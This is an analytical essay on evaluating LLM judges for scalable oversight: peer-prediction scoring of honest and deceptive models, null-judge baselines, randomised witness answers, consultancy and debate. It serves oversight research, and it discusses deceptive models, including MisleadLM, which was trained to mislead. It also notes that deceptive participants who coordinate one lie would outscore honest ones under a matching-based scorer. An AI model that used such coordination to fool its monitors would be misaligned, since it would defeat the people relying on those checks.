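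The inverse scaling is also less regular than the headline result suggests. In a further test, the researchers paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest one scored higher. The highest rate across 36 combinations of expert and participant was 80.6%, with a 7-billion-parameter expert and smaller participants of 1.5 billion. A 360-million-parameter expert did almost as well with participants of 3 billion, at 80.4%, but with a 3-billion-parameter expert and participants of 7 billion, the deceptive copy scored higher more often than not. The choice of expert model seems to matter at least as much as the difference in size.

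These two-participant contests are also hard to interpret because, with self-pairs left out, a consistent expert would give both participants the same score. Any difference must then come from inconsistent probabilities. Real experts do seem to be inconsistent. In the paper's law example, one participant's answer lowers the log-probability of another's by 16.4, but the reverse effect is an increase of 4.2. Qiu and colleagues present success with two participants as an advantage over majority voting, which can only produce a tie. The advantage may be real, but it does not follow from their theorem, and the self-pairs could account for some of it.

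### Honesty is easier to detect than correctness

An honest model can be wrong, so a judge of answers needs scores that also track correctness. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The baselines were direct judging, in which the expert marks an answer from 1 to 10, and a consistency-based method.

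| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| 360M | 0.098 | −0.023 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | 0.080 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.079 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.151 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction is the best of the three methods with the smallest experts and the worst with the largest. Its best result, 0.195 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, is slightly higher than the result of direct judging by a model six times as large. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

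The paper attributes the low correlations to a statistical artefact: a continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no label. But the highest possible correlation is usually far above the values in the table. A normally distributed score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, with half in each group, would have a correlation of about 0.80 with the label. The artefact also can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

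The circle puzzle suggests a possible explanation for the negative result. Honest participants who say 4 earn 0.10 on average, while those who say 3 earn 0.03, because agreement on an unexpected answer is worth more. This favours the better-informed participants when the uncommon answer is correct, but if the common answer were correct, the honest participants who were wrong would earn more. A stronger expert predicts right answers more often, so it may give little credit for agreement on them and a lot for agreement on a mistake. The paper does not test this explanation, but one could check whether the 7-billion-parameter expert gives especially high scores to shared errors.

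A model's mean score in a subject correlates more strongly with its accuracy there. The correlation is 0.50 overall and about 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Part of the overall correlation could again reflect difficulty, because models agree more and make fewer mistakes in easy subjects.

Comparisons between models on the same subjects are less affected by that problem. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, Llama models with 405 billion parameters tended to outscore those with 70 billion, which tended to outscore those with 8 billion. In another comparison, the model that scored higher in a subject also tended to be more accurate. So the method can help rank models. But if a stronger model gives the common correct answer more often, it will also agree with the others more often, and a matching rule could produce the same ranking.

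### The similarity objection and its two controls

Qiu and colleagues state the objection in an appendix. If honest answers resemble one another and most participants are honest, peer prediction might only reward similarity to the majority, which they say would greatly reduce its value. They propose two ways to remove this effect and consider either one enough. The first is to use participants from different model families, so that honest models don't resemble one another merely because they are copies. The second is to include equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, so that neither group has a majority.

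Their main run combined both controls, using one honest and one deceptive version each of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. Another run kept the three honest models but only the deceptive Llama, which restored the honest majority. In both runs, the capability gap had a similar effect to before. The pattern also appeared with MisleadLM, which had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback rather than through a deceptive prompt.

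The controls rule out some simple explanations. If honest answers scored well only because copies of one model shared a style, mixing model families should have weakened the result. If the method only counted honest and deceptive participants, equal numbers of each should have produced a tie.

However, neither control removes the resemblance that comes from telling the truth. Honest models from different families often reach the same answer, and may use the same numbers and steps, because they are solving the same problem. Deceptive models can each invent a different falsehood. When they do, honest answers will resemble one another more than deceptive answers do, even if the groups are the same size and come from the same three families.

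The paper doesn't calculate how large this effect could be, but an example shows it can be substantial. Suppose each multiple-choice question has one right answer and three wrong ones. Each honest participant is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, while each deceptive participant always picks a wrong answer at random. Two honest participants agree 52% of the time, two deceptive ones agree 33% of the time, and an honest and a deceptive one agree 10% of the time.

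Suppose each participant's score is the number of others who gave the same answer. With three honest and three deceptive participants, an honest one scores 1.34 on average and a deceptive one 0.97. Honest participants score higher without being a majority or sharing a style, and without the scorer assessing any answers. With ten possible wrong answers instead of three, the averages are 1.09 and 0.29. Free-form questions allow many more wrong answers, so the gap could be larger there.

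The two controls therefore don't show whether peer prediction does more than match answers. An expert could detect that one answer's reasoning makes another answer more likely even when the two share little wording. This ability might be useful, and it would also survive both controls. To distinguish it from matching, a tester would have to make false answers agree as closely as true ones do, for example by giving all the deceptive participants the same lie. In the multiple-choice example, three deceptive participants who coordinated their lies would each match 2.3 others on average, well above the 1.34 for honest ones, so a scorer that relied on matching would score the lie higher.

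### When deceivers are half the group or more

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants in groups of four, all copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral 7B as the expert, the honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive participants scored higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants scored higher when one or two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

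The simple matching rule from the multiple-choice example, with three possible wrong answers, gives a similar sequence.

| Honest and deceptive participants | Average matches for an honest one | Average matches for a deceptive one | Favoured by the 7B expert | Favoured by the 360M expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1.14 | 0.30 | Honest | Honest |
| 2 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.53 | Deceptive | Honest |
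| 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.77 | Deceptive | Mixed |

The matching rule gives the same result as the small expert in the first two rows and favours deception in the third, where the small expert's results conflict. It would also favour deception at two against two, like the larger expert, if the deceptive answers resembled each other more than the honest ones did. That could easily happen when the deceptive participants are copies of one model. The larger expert might also give more credit for agreement on falsehoods because it rates them as less probable.

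In another comparison with the small expert, the researchers held the other participants' answers fixed and compared a participant's score when honest with its score when deceptive. Honesty scored higher in aggregate for every mix, including the one with three deceivers. This test is closer to the theorem's claim because it compares a participant with itself rather than with others. But matching can produce this result too. Suppose a participant has one honest and two deceptive companions, and there are ten possible wrong answers. It would match 0.56 companions on average if it were honest and 0.23 if it were deceptive, because deceivers usually tell different lies.

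These results could have come from an expert that can assess an answer or from one that cannot. The direct test is to replace the expert with a program that measures only similarity, score the same answers again, and see how much of the original result remains.

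## Baseline judges that cannot reason

A *null judge* is a scoring rule built so that it cannot evaluate an answer. The tester runs it on the same items as the real judge, and its score is one that a judge can get without evaluating the answers.

This kind of baseline is older than LLM judges. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that never saw the premise. On SNLI, a large dataset, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. It did better than always giving the most common label on six of ten datasets, and on one of them it beat the best reported result. A high score on those datasets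 was therefore poor evidence that a model had compared the two sentences. Researchers still use this control; for example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model for the same reason.

Constant answers are an even simpler control. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM judges on three benchmarks gave top-ranked scores to a specially crafted response that was the same for every prompt, although ordinary constant answers won less than 1% of their comparisons.

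### Building the null judges

The tester starts with a fixed set of items, each containing a question, a witness's answer, a candidate answer and a label for whether the candidate answer is right. The label must come from a source that neither the judge nor the witness influenced. The tester records the real judge's verdict on every item, preferably as a score, and then gives the null judges the same text. Some null judges need a threshold, such as the similarity above which they accept an answer. The tester should tune this threshold as well as possible on separate questions, because the real judge can easily outperform a badly tuned null judge.

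| Null judge | What it keeps | What it loses | What the real judge shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | The witness's answer | The question and the candidate answer | It corrects more of the witness's errors than it adds |
| Exact-answer matcher | Whether the final answers are identical | Paraphrases and working | It recognises equivalent answers, or does more |
| Word overlap | Shared vocabulary | Word order and meaning | It recognises paraphrase, or does more |
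| Cosine similarity of embeddings | Broad similarity of meaning | Small differences, such as one digit | It notices details, or does more |
| Paraphrase or entailment classifier | Whether the answers mean the same | Any means of telling which is right | Its verdicts contain something besides agreement with the witness |
| Real judge without the question | Both answers, and the judge's own habits | What the candidate was asked | It uses the question |
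| Real judge with a witness answer from another question | The question, the candidate answer and the presence of a witness | Anything relevant the witness said | It uses the content of the witness's answer |

The copier takes one line of code. If the task is to give an answer, it returns the witness's answer. If the task is to choose between two answers after hearing an argument for one of them, it chooses the one the witness argued for. Its accuracy is therefore the same as the witness's, and there is no need to run it. Readers can't compare a judge with the copier unless the report gives the witness's accuracy as well as the judge's.

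Before using an exact-answer matcher, the tester should remove differences in capitalization, punctuation and units, and convert number words such as "twenty" to digits. A looser matcher accepts any candidate answer that contains the witness's answer. It handles wordy answers, but it can also accept answers that disagree with the witness's. For example, if the witness says 20, it will accept "the answer is 23, not 20".

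### Why the matcher has to understand paraphrase

Suppose that in the earlier counting problem, where the right answer is 20, the witness says "There are 20 such numbers", one candidate says "There are 23 such numbers" and another says "The count comes to twenty". A common measure of word overlap divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. The wrong answer shares four of six words with the witness's and scores 0.67, while the right answer shares none and scores 0. A real judge that accepts "twenty" and rejects 23 easily beats a null judge that uses this measure, and it can do so without reasoning about divisibility.

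The effect on a judge's apparent skill can be large. In the earlier example, a pure matcher was correct on 92% of items, including the 54% of all items where the candidate and witness were both right. Suppose a third of those right answers share no wording with the witness's, while shared errors always use the same words. A matcher that compares wording will wrongly reject those answers, which make up 18% of all items, and its accuracy will fall to 74%. A matcher that compares meaning will stay at 92%. A tester whose only baseline is word overlap would mistake this 18-point difference for judgement.

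Embeddings are the usual next step. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text, and training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two of them line up,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

where the top is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. This measure should recognise "twenty", but two sentences that differ by one digit have nearly everything else in common, so it may still rate 23 as very close to 20.

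Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, show that embedding matching can be worse than string matching. They graded four models' answers to four sets of factual questions with the "contains" rule and with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, accepting any answer with a BERTScore above 0.5. After correcting for chance, the string rule agreed with human graders more closely in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, because BERTScore accepted too many wrong answers. This may be partly due to the threshold, which the researchers fixed in advance.

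LLM judges did far better in the same study. On one model's answers to the AmbigQA dataset, five LLM judges scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement much like Scott's π. The string rule scored 0.52 and BERTScore 0.28. But all five judges saw the reference answer and were instructed to check the candidate answer against it. So a judge can beat both baselines by this much when its task is only to match one answer against another.

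The demanding control is therefore a semantic matcher, a null judge that detects when two answers mean the same thing. The tester can build one from an *entailment classifier*, a model trained to predict whether one statement implies another, by running it in both directions. If each answer implies the other, they are paraphrases. Short answers should first be expanded into full sentences, because "a third of them" matches 20 only for a reader who knows that there are 60 numbers. The expanded answer could be "A third of the whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 4 or by 6".

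A capable LLM, told to compare two answers and ignore the truth, would probably be even better at matching. But like many of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested, it may not ignore the truth, and then it is evaluating. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, Qwen-3-30B followed its instructions in 49% of verdicts, while the version that thinks before answering did so in 85%. Before using such a matcher, the tester should check that it accepts matching answers as readily when they are wrong as when they are right. If it doesn't, it can't serve as a null judge, because a real judge that only ties with it might still be evaluating.

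### Removing the question or the relevant witness

The last two controls in the table use the real judge with part of its input missing. These controls keep any biases the judge has, such as favoring long or confident answers, which no similarity measure would reproduce.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of reward models, models trained to score answers. In one experiment, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters picked the best of 16 solutions written by a model with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 64.4% without selection and 66.5% with it. When the reward model could not see the question, accuracy was still 66.1%. With four solutions to choose from, removing the question reduced accuracy more, from 66.2% to 65.3%.

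Xu and colleagues conclude that these models put little weight on understanding the problem, but their other tests show that the reward model's scores do depend on whether the solution fits the question. Pairing a solution with the question from another problem changed the scores more than deleting the question did, and replacing the numbers in the question changed them most. The model can still rank several solutions to the same problem without the question, perhaps because the solutions restate it and their arithmetic can be checked separately.

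A judge that can't see the question can still reason by finding a mistake in the working, so removing the question produces a true null judge only if the tester also cuts both answers down to their final values. Comparing a judge's results with and without the question can also overstate how well it evaluates answers, because it may have needed the question only to see that "a third of them" means 20.

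The other control gives the judge a witness answer to a different question. It tests whether an improvement comes from what the witness said or merely from having a witness, since any witness answer might make a judge stricter or more lenient. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used a similar swap as a sanity check on a peer-prediction score for written reviews. When they replaced a review with one of a different paper or restaurant, the score fell significantly. But a crude baseline score that used only the numerical ratings also fell significantly, so even a crude score can pass this check.

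The swapped answer should at least be of the right type. Lee and colleagues replaced people with people and places with places, but a random swap could still pair a question about the best goalkeeper with somebody who had never played football. Most of their judges departed from randomly swapped references far more often than from plausible false ones. On questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at grading against the reference fell by 33.4 points after a random swap and by 3.5 after a plausible one. A judge that spots an absurd witness answer may use its own knowledge instead, and the control then measures that knowledge.

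Even a clean result from the swap can show only that a judge depends on what the witness says. The accuracy of a judge that only matches answers to the witness's statement also collapses when the witness answers the wrong question, because the judge has nothing useful to match. The tester still needs the semantic matcher to distinguish matching from checking the witness's argument.

### How rankings hide matching

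Many studies validate a judge by asking whether it ranks a set of models in the same order as people do. A rule that only matches strings can pass this test. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judges, two of them string-matching rules, grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The "contains" rule accepted a response if one of the reference answers appeared in it. Its individual verdicts agreed only moderately with people's, scoring 64 on Scott's π (scaled to a maximum of 100), while the best LLM judges scored in the high 80s. Yet the rule's ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's and better than those of the best Llama judges.

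The explanation is that a consistent error lowers every model's score without changing the order. A matching judge with an imperfect witness has the same property. Keep the earlier assumptions, in which the witness is right on 90% of questions, candidates are right or wrong independently of it, and half of the joint errors are identical. If a candidate is right with probability $p$, a pure matcher accepts its answers with probability

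$$0.9p + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times (1-p) = 0.05 + 0.85p.$$

The matcher gives scores of 73%, 56% and 39% to candidates that are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. It ranks them correctly without assessing any of their answers.

The matcher's ranking fails when a candidate is more accurate than the witness, which is the case that matters most for oversight. A candidate that is always right scores only 90%, because the matcher rejects its answer whenever the witness is wrong, while a candidate that shares all the witness's errors scores 100%. A ranking study is unlikely to reveal this failure if all its candidates are weaker than the witness and come from different developers.

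More recent work has found other gaps between overall and item-by-item agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, and 36 of them had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Only 27 of those 36 also met a standard based on Cohen's kappa.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five LLM judges with human votes on 4,000 head-to-head contests between nine systems. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two judges each reached 0.889, which means they ordered 34 of the 36 pairs as people did. The study then simulated judges that disagreed with people just as often as the real ones, but at random. Every real judge's τ fell within the range that such random errors would produce 95% of the time. A ranking of only nine systems therefore can't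 show whether a judge's errors are random or follow a pattern, as they would if the judge were matching.

Judges can also agree because they share a shortcut, so agreement doesn't show that they are evaluating the answers. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, had four LLM judges rank the same models. Their rankings had a concordance of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the paper suggests that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may well be true, and the concordance does rule out noise, but four judges that all rewarded resemblance to the same kind of answer would agree just as closely.

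### Giving no credit for shallow overlap

Instead of comparing a score with a null judge's afterwards, Lu and colleagues remove some of the resemblance from the score itself. Their basic method, like Qiu and colleagues', rewards a review for helping a language model predict another review of the same paper. With $A_s$ for the review that earns the score and $A_t$ for the one the model predicts, the score is

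$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s).$$

This has an obvious weakness. A lazy reviewer who paraphrases the abstract will use many of the words that any other reviewer uses, and will earn credit for them. The second version therefore shows the predicting model a *synopsis* $\theta$, such as the abstract, along with the review:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s, \theta).$$

Subtracting $\log \Pr(A_t \mid \theta)$, the score for the synopsis alone, shows why this works. The reviewer can't affect that term, so subtracting it doesn't change anyone's incentives. The remainder is how much the review improves the score over the synopsis alone. A review that only repeats the abstract adds no information, so its improvement is zero. Under ideal predictions, the average improvement from an honest, careful review is $I(A_s;A_t \mid \theta)$, the same conditional mutual information that defines the matching null, with the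 synopsis in place of the measure of resemblance.

The researchers tested both versions on reviews of ICLR 2020 conference submissions, written before AI-written reviews were common. GPT-4 first rewrote each review in a standard format to remove style and superficial summary. Llama-2 70B supplied the probabilities. The researchers then replaced a human review with one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which they assumed was worse, and measured how far the score fell over 500 pairs.

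| Replacement written by | Synopsis shown? | Average fall in score | Standard deviation | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 10.02 | 19.29 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 9.20 | 14.17 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | No | 2.90 | 20.49 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 5.36 | 14.72 | 0.36 |

The two versions score on different scales, so the last column gives the fairer comparison. The synopsis helps most in comparisons with GPT-4, which is presumably better at writing plausible things about an abstract. The effect on a single pair is still modest. The differences roughly follow a bell curve, which implies that the human review outscores GPT-4's in about 56% of pairs without the synopsis and 64% with it.

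Conditioning on a synopsis removes credit only for similarities that the synopsis contains. Two reviewers who misread the same theorem will still earn credit for agreeing, unless the misreading is in the abstract. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, honest models are similar in that they reach the same answer, which no summary of the question would include. But a tester could put the target's final answer into both of the expert's prompts. A source would then earn nothing for naming the same answer, and could score well only if its working helped to predict the target's working. If honest sources lost their advantage, the original result probably came from matching final answers, but if they kept it, shared phrases could still explain it.

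### Whether the judge adds anything

The null judges see the same items as the real judge, so the tester can compare each null judge with the real one item by item. The simplest method is to count only the items that one of the two judges got right and the other got wrong. If the two are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that got such an item right, as in a series of fair coin tosses.

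This is a fair test of accuracy but a poor test of evaluation. Suppose a judge evaluates 500 items in the same proportions as the earlier example and gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, whether or not the candidate agrees with the witness.

| Candidate and witness | Judge's verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Accept | 216 | 2 | 99% |
| Agree | Reject | 54 | 8 | 87% |
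| Disagree | Accept | 24 | 38 | 39% |
| Disagree | Reject | 6 | 152 | 4% |

The pure matcher is correct on 460 items and the judge on 400. Only the matcher is correct on 92 items and only the judge on 32, a difference far too large to be chance. The judge's verdicts are still informative, both when the candidate and witness agree and when they disagree. When they agree, a rejection by the judge lowers the chance that the answer is right from 96% to 87%.

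An *incremental-prediction test* looks for this directly. It asks whether the judge's score helps to predict correctness once the null judge's score is known. The usual tool is a logistic regression,

$$\log \frac{P(C=1)}{P(C=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 R,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the candidate answer is right, $V$ is the judge's score and $R$ is the similarity of the candidate's answer to the witness's. The coefficient that matters is $\beta_1$. If the judge only matches, and $R$ captures the resemblance it uses, $\beta_1$ is zero.

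In the example, $V$ is 1 when the judge accepts and $R$ is 1 when the answers agree. Among the agreeing answers, the odds of being right are 216 to 2 if the judge accepts and 54 to 8 if it rejects, so acceptance multiplies the odds by 16. The same calculation for the disagreeing answers also gives 16. The regression therefore estimates $\beta_1$ as the natural logarithm of 16, about 2.8. It could not estimate $\beta_1$ for the pure matcher, because the matcher's verdict and $R$ would be the same variable.

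Combining the judge with the matcher doesn't improve accuracy. The best guess is still to accept every agreeing answer and reject every other, because 87% is above one half and 39% is below it. But the combination does improve the probability attached to each guess, which helps if someone must decide which answers to send to an expert. The tester should therefore measure the gain by *log loss*, which penalises a prediction more the less probability it gave to the true outcome, on questions not used to fit the regression.

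The shuffling method described earlier is a *permutation test*, which checks whether chance could have produced the result. In the example, shuffling the verdicts separately within the agreeing and the disagreeing items leaves an average of about 219 of the 300 right answers accepted, with a standard deviation of less than 3. The judge accepted 240, so chance is not a credible explanation.

In both tests, the regression should include the scores of several null judges and a measure of difficulty, to guard against the two confounds described earlier. Candidate answers to the same question are not independent, so the tester should resample whole questions when estimating uncertainty.

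A test can also fail for lack of data. Suppose the judge had accepted 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, regardless of the witness. It would still be evaluating, but its total would be only about 1.2 standard deviations above the shuffled average, so a test with 500 items would usually miss it. Adding more ordinary items improves the test slowly, because few of them expose a matcher.

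## Changing the witness's answer while holding the question fixed

On ordinary questions, a witness is usually right, and the questions it gets wrong are usually the hard ones. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing the witness's answer. For each question, the tester prepares a correct witness answer and a false one, then picks one at random. The question and the candidate answer stay the same, so apart from the judge's own randomness, only the witness's answer can change the verdict.

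The tester needs both a right and a wrong candidate answer to each question, because a judge that accepts everything would also give the same verdict both times if only the witness's answer changed. In the counting problem, where the right answer is 20 and the tempting mistake gives 23, this produces four combinations of candidate and witness answers.

| Candidate | Witness | Cell | Matcher | Evaluator |
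|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Shared correct answer | Accept | Accept |
| 20 | 23 | Only candidate right | Reject | Accept |
| 23 | 20 | Only witness right | Reject | Reject |
| 23 | 23 | Shared error | Accept | Reject |

The matcher's verdict follows the witness and the evaluator's follows the truth. Most real judges will do some of each, and the acceptance rates in the four cells show how much. Write $a_{RW}$ for the acceptance rate when the candidate is right and the witness wrong, and likewise for the other cells, with the candidate always first. The effect of truth and the effect of resemblance are then

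$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{RR} + a_{RW}) - (a_{WR} + a_{WW})\right], \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{RR} + a_{WW}) - (a_{RW} + a_{WR})\right].$$

A pure matcher has a truth effect of $T = 0$ and a resemblance effect of $M = 1$, a perfect evaluator has $T = 1$ and $M = 0$, and a judge that accepts everything scores zero on both. As a mixed example, a judge might accept 60% of answers when the candidate and witness share the correct answer, 40% when only the candidate is right, 25% when only the witness is right, and 45% when they share the same error. Its truth effect is 15 points and its resemblance effect is 20. The truth effect is what matters here. A large resemblance effect is not a fault in itself, since a sensible judge gives some weight to a good witness.

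The most useful comparison is between cases where the candidate and the witness give the same correct answer and cases where they give the same wrong answer. A judge that only checks whether the answers match would accept both equally often, so any difference in acceptance rates violates the matching null. If the judge has to give its own answer, there is no candidate answer to vary, so the tester compares how often the judge follows the witness when the witness is right and when it is wrong. This tests the copying null directly.

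A language model can judge all four versions of a question, because nothing carries over between separate calls. People remember what they read, so each person should see only one version. For this reason, each participant in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* judged a single debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses the core of the design with a language model as judge. GPT-4o-mini judges 100 school maths questions in two separate runs, reading a case for the right answer in one and for a plausible wrong answer in the other, and the researchers compare the arguing model's scores in the two runs.

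### Writing a false answer that looks like a true one

The two witness answers should differ only in whether they are correct. Lee and colleagues list earlier findings that LLM judges favour answers that are longer, well formatted or express no uncertainty. If the false answers are shorter or express more uncertainty than the true ones, a judge can reject them without detecting the errors, and the test will measure the judge's stylistic preferences.

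One method is to have the same model write both answers under the same instructions, with the same length, layout and degree of confidence, changing only the conclusion it must defend. This can fail because models trained to be honest may argue badly for a falsehood, a limitation Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments. The models may also drift towards the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had each debater argue consistently from a general stance fixed in advance, to keep the two from expressing the same position in different words. Debaters were also told to stay within 100 words per turn.

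A safer method is to write the true answer first, then make the false one by changing as little as possible. For the counting problem, the true answer could be "There are 15 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 6. Five numbers are on both lists, so the count is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20." The false one would be "There are 15 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 6. Two numbers are on both lists, so the count is 15 + 10 − 2 = 23." The writer has to carry the change through to the final count. If the false answer still finished with 20, a judge could reject it for bad arithmetic without knowing anything about common multiples.

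The mistake should also be one that people or models make. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 write plausible false answers, kept only those that all 13 judges recognised as false, and had people check every item. That filter suited their study, which set a judge's knowledge against a reference, but it would spoil a test of a weak judge because it removes the falsehoods that the judge might believe.

Before the judge sees anything, someone who has not seen the answer key should confirm that each false answer is false, since some questions have two right answers. The tester should also train a simple classifier to separate the true witness answers from the false ones using only length, layout and hedging words, similar to Poliak and colleagues' classifier, which was not given the premise. If the classifier beats chance on new questions, the answers need rewriting.

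### Rewording and single-step edits

Answers with similar wording usually agree in meaning too, but the tester can vary the two separately, either by rewording the witness's solution without changing its content or by changing one decisive step and keeping nearly all the words. In the counting problem, a reworded version of the true solution might be "Counting in fours gives 15 numbers and counting in sixes gives 10. Take away the five repeats and a third of the sixty remain." The single-step edit is the false solution above, which differs from the true one by a few characters.

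When the witness is correct, these edits detect only a judge that matches by wording. To distinguish a judge that matches by meaning from one that evaluates answers, the tester has to apply the same edits to a false witness answer. The reworded candidate then repeats the witness's error, and the single-step edit corrects it.

| Witness | Candidate | Candidate is | Matcher by wording | Matcher by meaning | Evaluator |
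|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Reworded | Right | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Right | One step made false | Wrong | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Wrong | Reworded | Wrong | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Wrong | False step corrected | Right | Accept | Reject | Accept |

The matcher by meaning is right whenever the witness is right, and the matcher by wording is right whenever the witness is wrong, even though it has understood nothing. Both score 50% overall, but a tester who used only one half of the table could mistake one of them for a judge that evaluates answers.

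One task in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study comes close to a single-step edit. PrOntoQA is a set of artificial logic puzzles, each with a chain of reasoning, and the researchers made false versions by swapping "is" and "is not". They read 12 debates on these puzzles that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. Word overlap would not have helped the judge, since the false version shares nearly all its words with the true one, but 12 transcripts are too few to show what the judge relied on instead.

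### How many items the test needs

Suppose that a judge accepts 60% of shared correct answers and 45% of shared errors. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of items in each cell is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.55\right]}{(0.60 - 0.45)^2} \approx 170.$$

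The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the chosen significance and power. The term in square brackets is the random variation in the two acceptance rates, and the denominator is the squared difference between them. Because the difference is squared, small differences take many more items to detect. Detecting a gap half as large, 60% against 52.5%, requires about 680 items per cell.

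For the 15-point gap, the tester has to construct 340 items, 170 of each kind. Natural data would require far more. In the earlier five-cell example, shared errors made up 2% of the items, so collecting 170 of them would take about 8,500 questions. Those questions would also include about 4,600 shared correct answers, when only 170 are needed. A tester who uses all the shared correct answers can manage with about 90 shared errors, but collecting those still takes roughly 4,500 questions, each with a reliable label.

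Another advantage of constructed items is that the same question can supply both a shared correct answer and a shared error. If the judge tends to be strict or lenient about a whole question, comparing its two verdicts on that question cancels some of the variation. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two verdicts, about 120 questions would be enough. The tester should then use a paired test, which counts only the questions on which the two verdicts differ. The calculation has to count questions rather than rewordings, because rewordings of the same question are not independent items.

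### Consultancy and debate

Research on scalable oversight already has a version of the randomised witness. In the standard form of consultancy, the researchers assign the consultant one of two answers to defend, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. If the judge sides with right consultants at a rate $f_R$ and with wrong ones at a rate $f_W$, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f_R + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - f_W) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_R - f_W).$$

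A judge that satisfies the copying null follows right and wrong consultants equally often ($f_R = f_W$), so it scores 50% however often it follows them. A judge can score above 50% only by following right consultants more often than wrong ones. The formula also helps explain an earlier experiment described in *Confirmation bias*, in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate. Since agreement alone doesn't lower accuracy in this set-up, agreement must have risen more when the stronger consultants were wrong than when they were right.

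In debate, the judge hears a witness for the right answer and a witness for the wrong one together. Deferring can't settle the question because the witnesses disagree, and if their arguments are alike in style, a judge that picks one without assessing them also scores 50%.

Kenton and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024 on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three were extractive tasks, in which the arguing models could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Five were closed tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, in which the judge and the arguing models had the same information. The ninth combined text and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, all of which are now old and weak.

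Debate gave higher accuracy than assigned consultancy on every task, but it did not always beat the judge answering alone. On the extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, though showing the judge the article helped more. On the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 did not (p = 0.1), and both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. The researchers reasonably call consultancy a weak baseline for debate because the consultant is wrong so often, but those frequent errors also make it a good test of whether the judge copies the consultant.

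In *open consultancy*, where the consultant picks its own side, it chose correctly on 84% of closed questions, 88% of extractive questions and 71% of questions with images. The judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen rightly or wrongly, which is almost exactly what we would expect under the copying null. In open debate, where a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the choice was right and much better when it was wrong.

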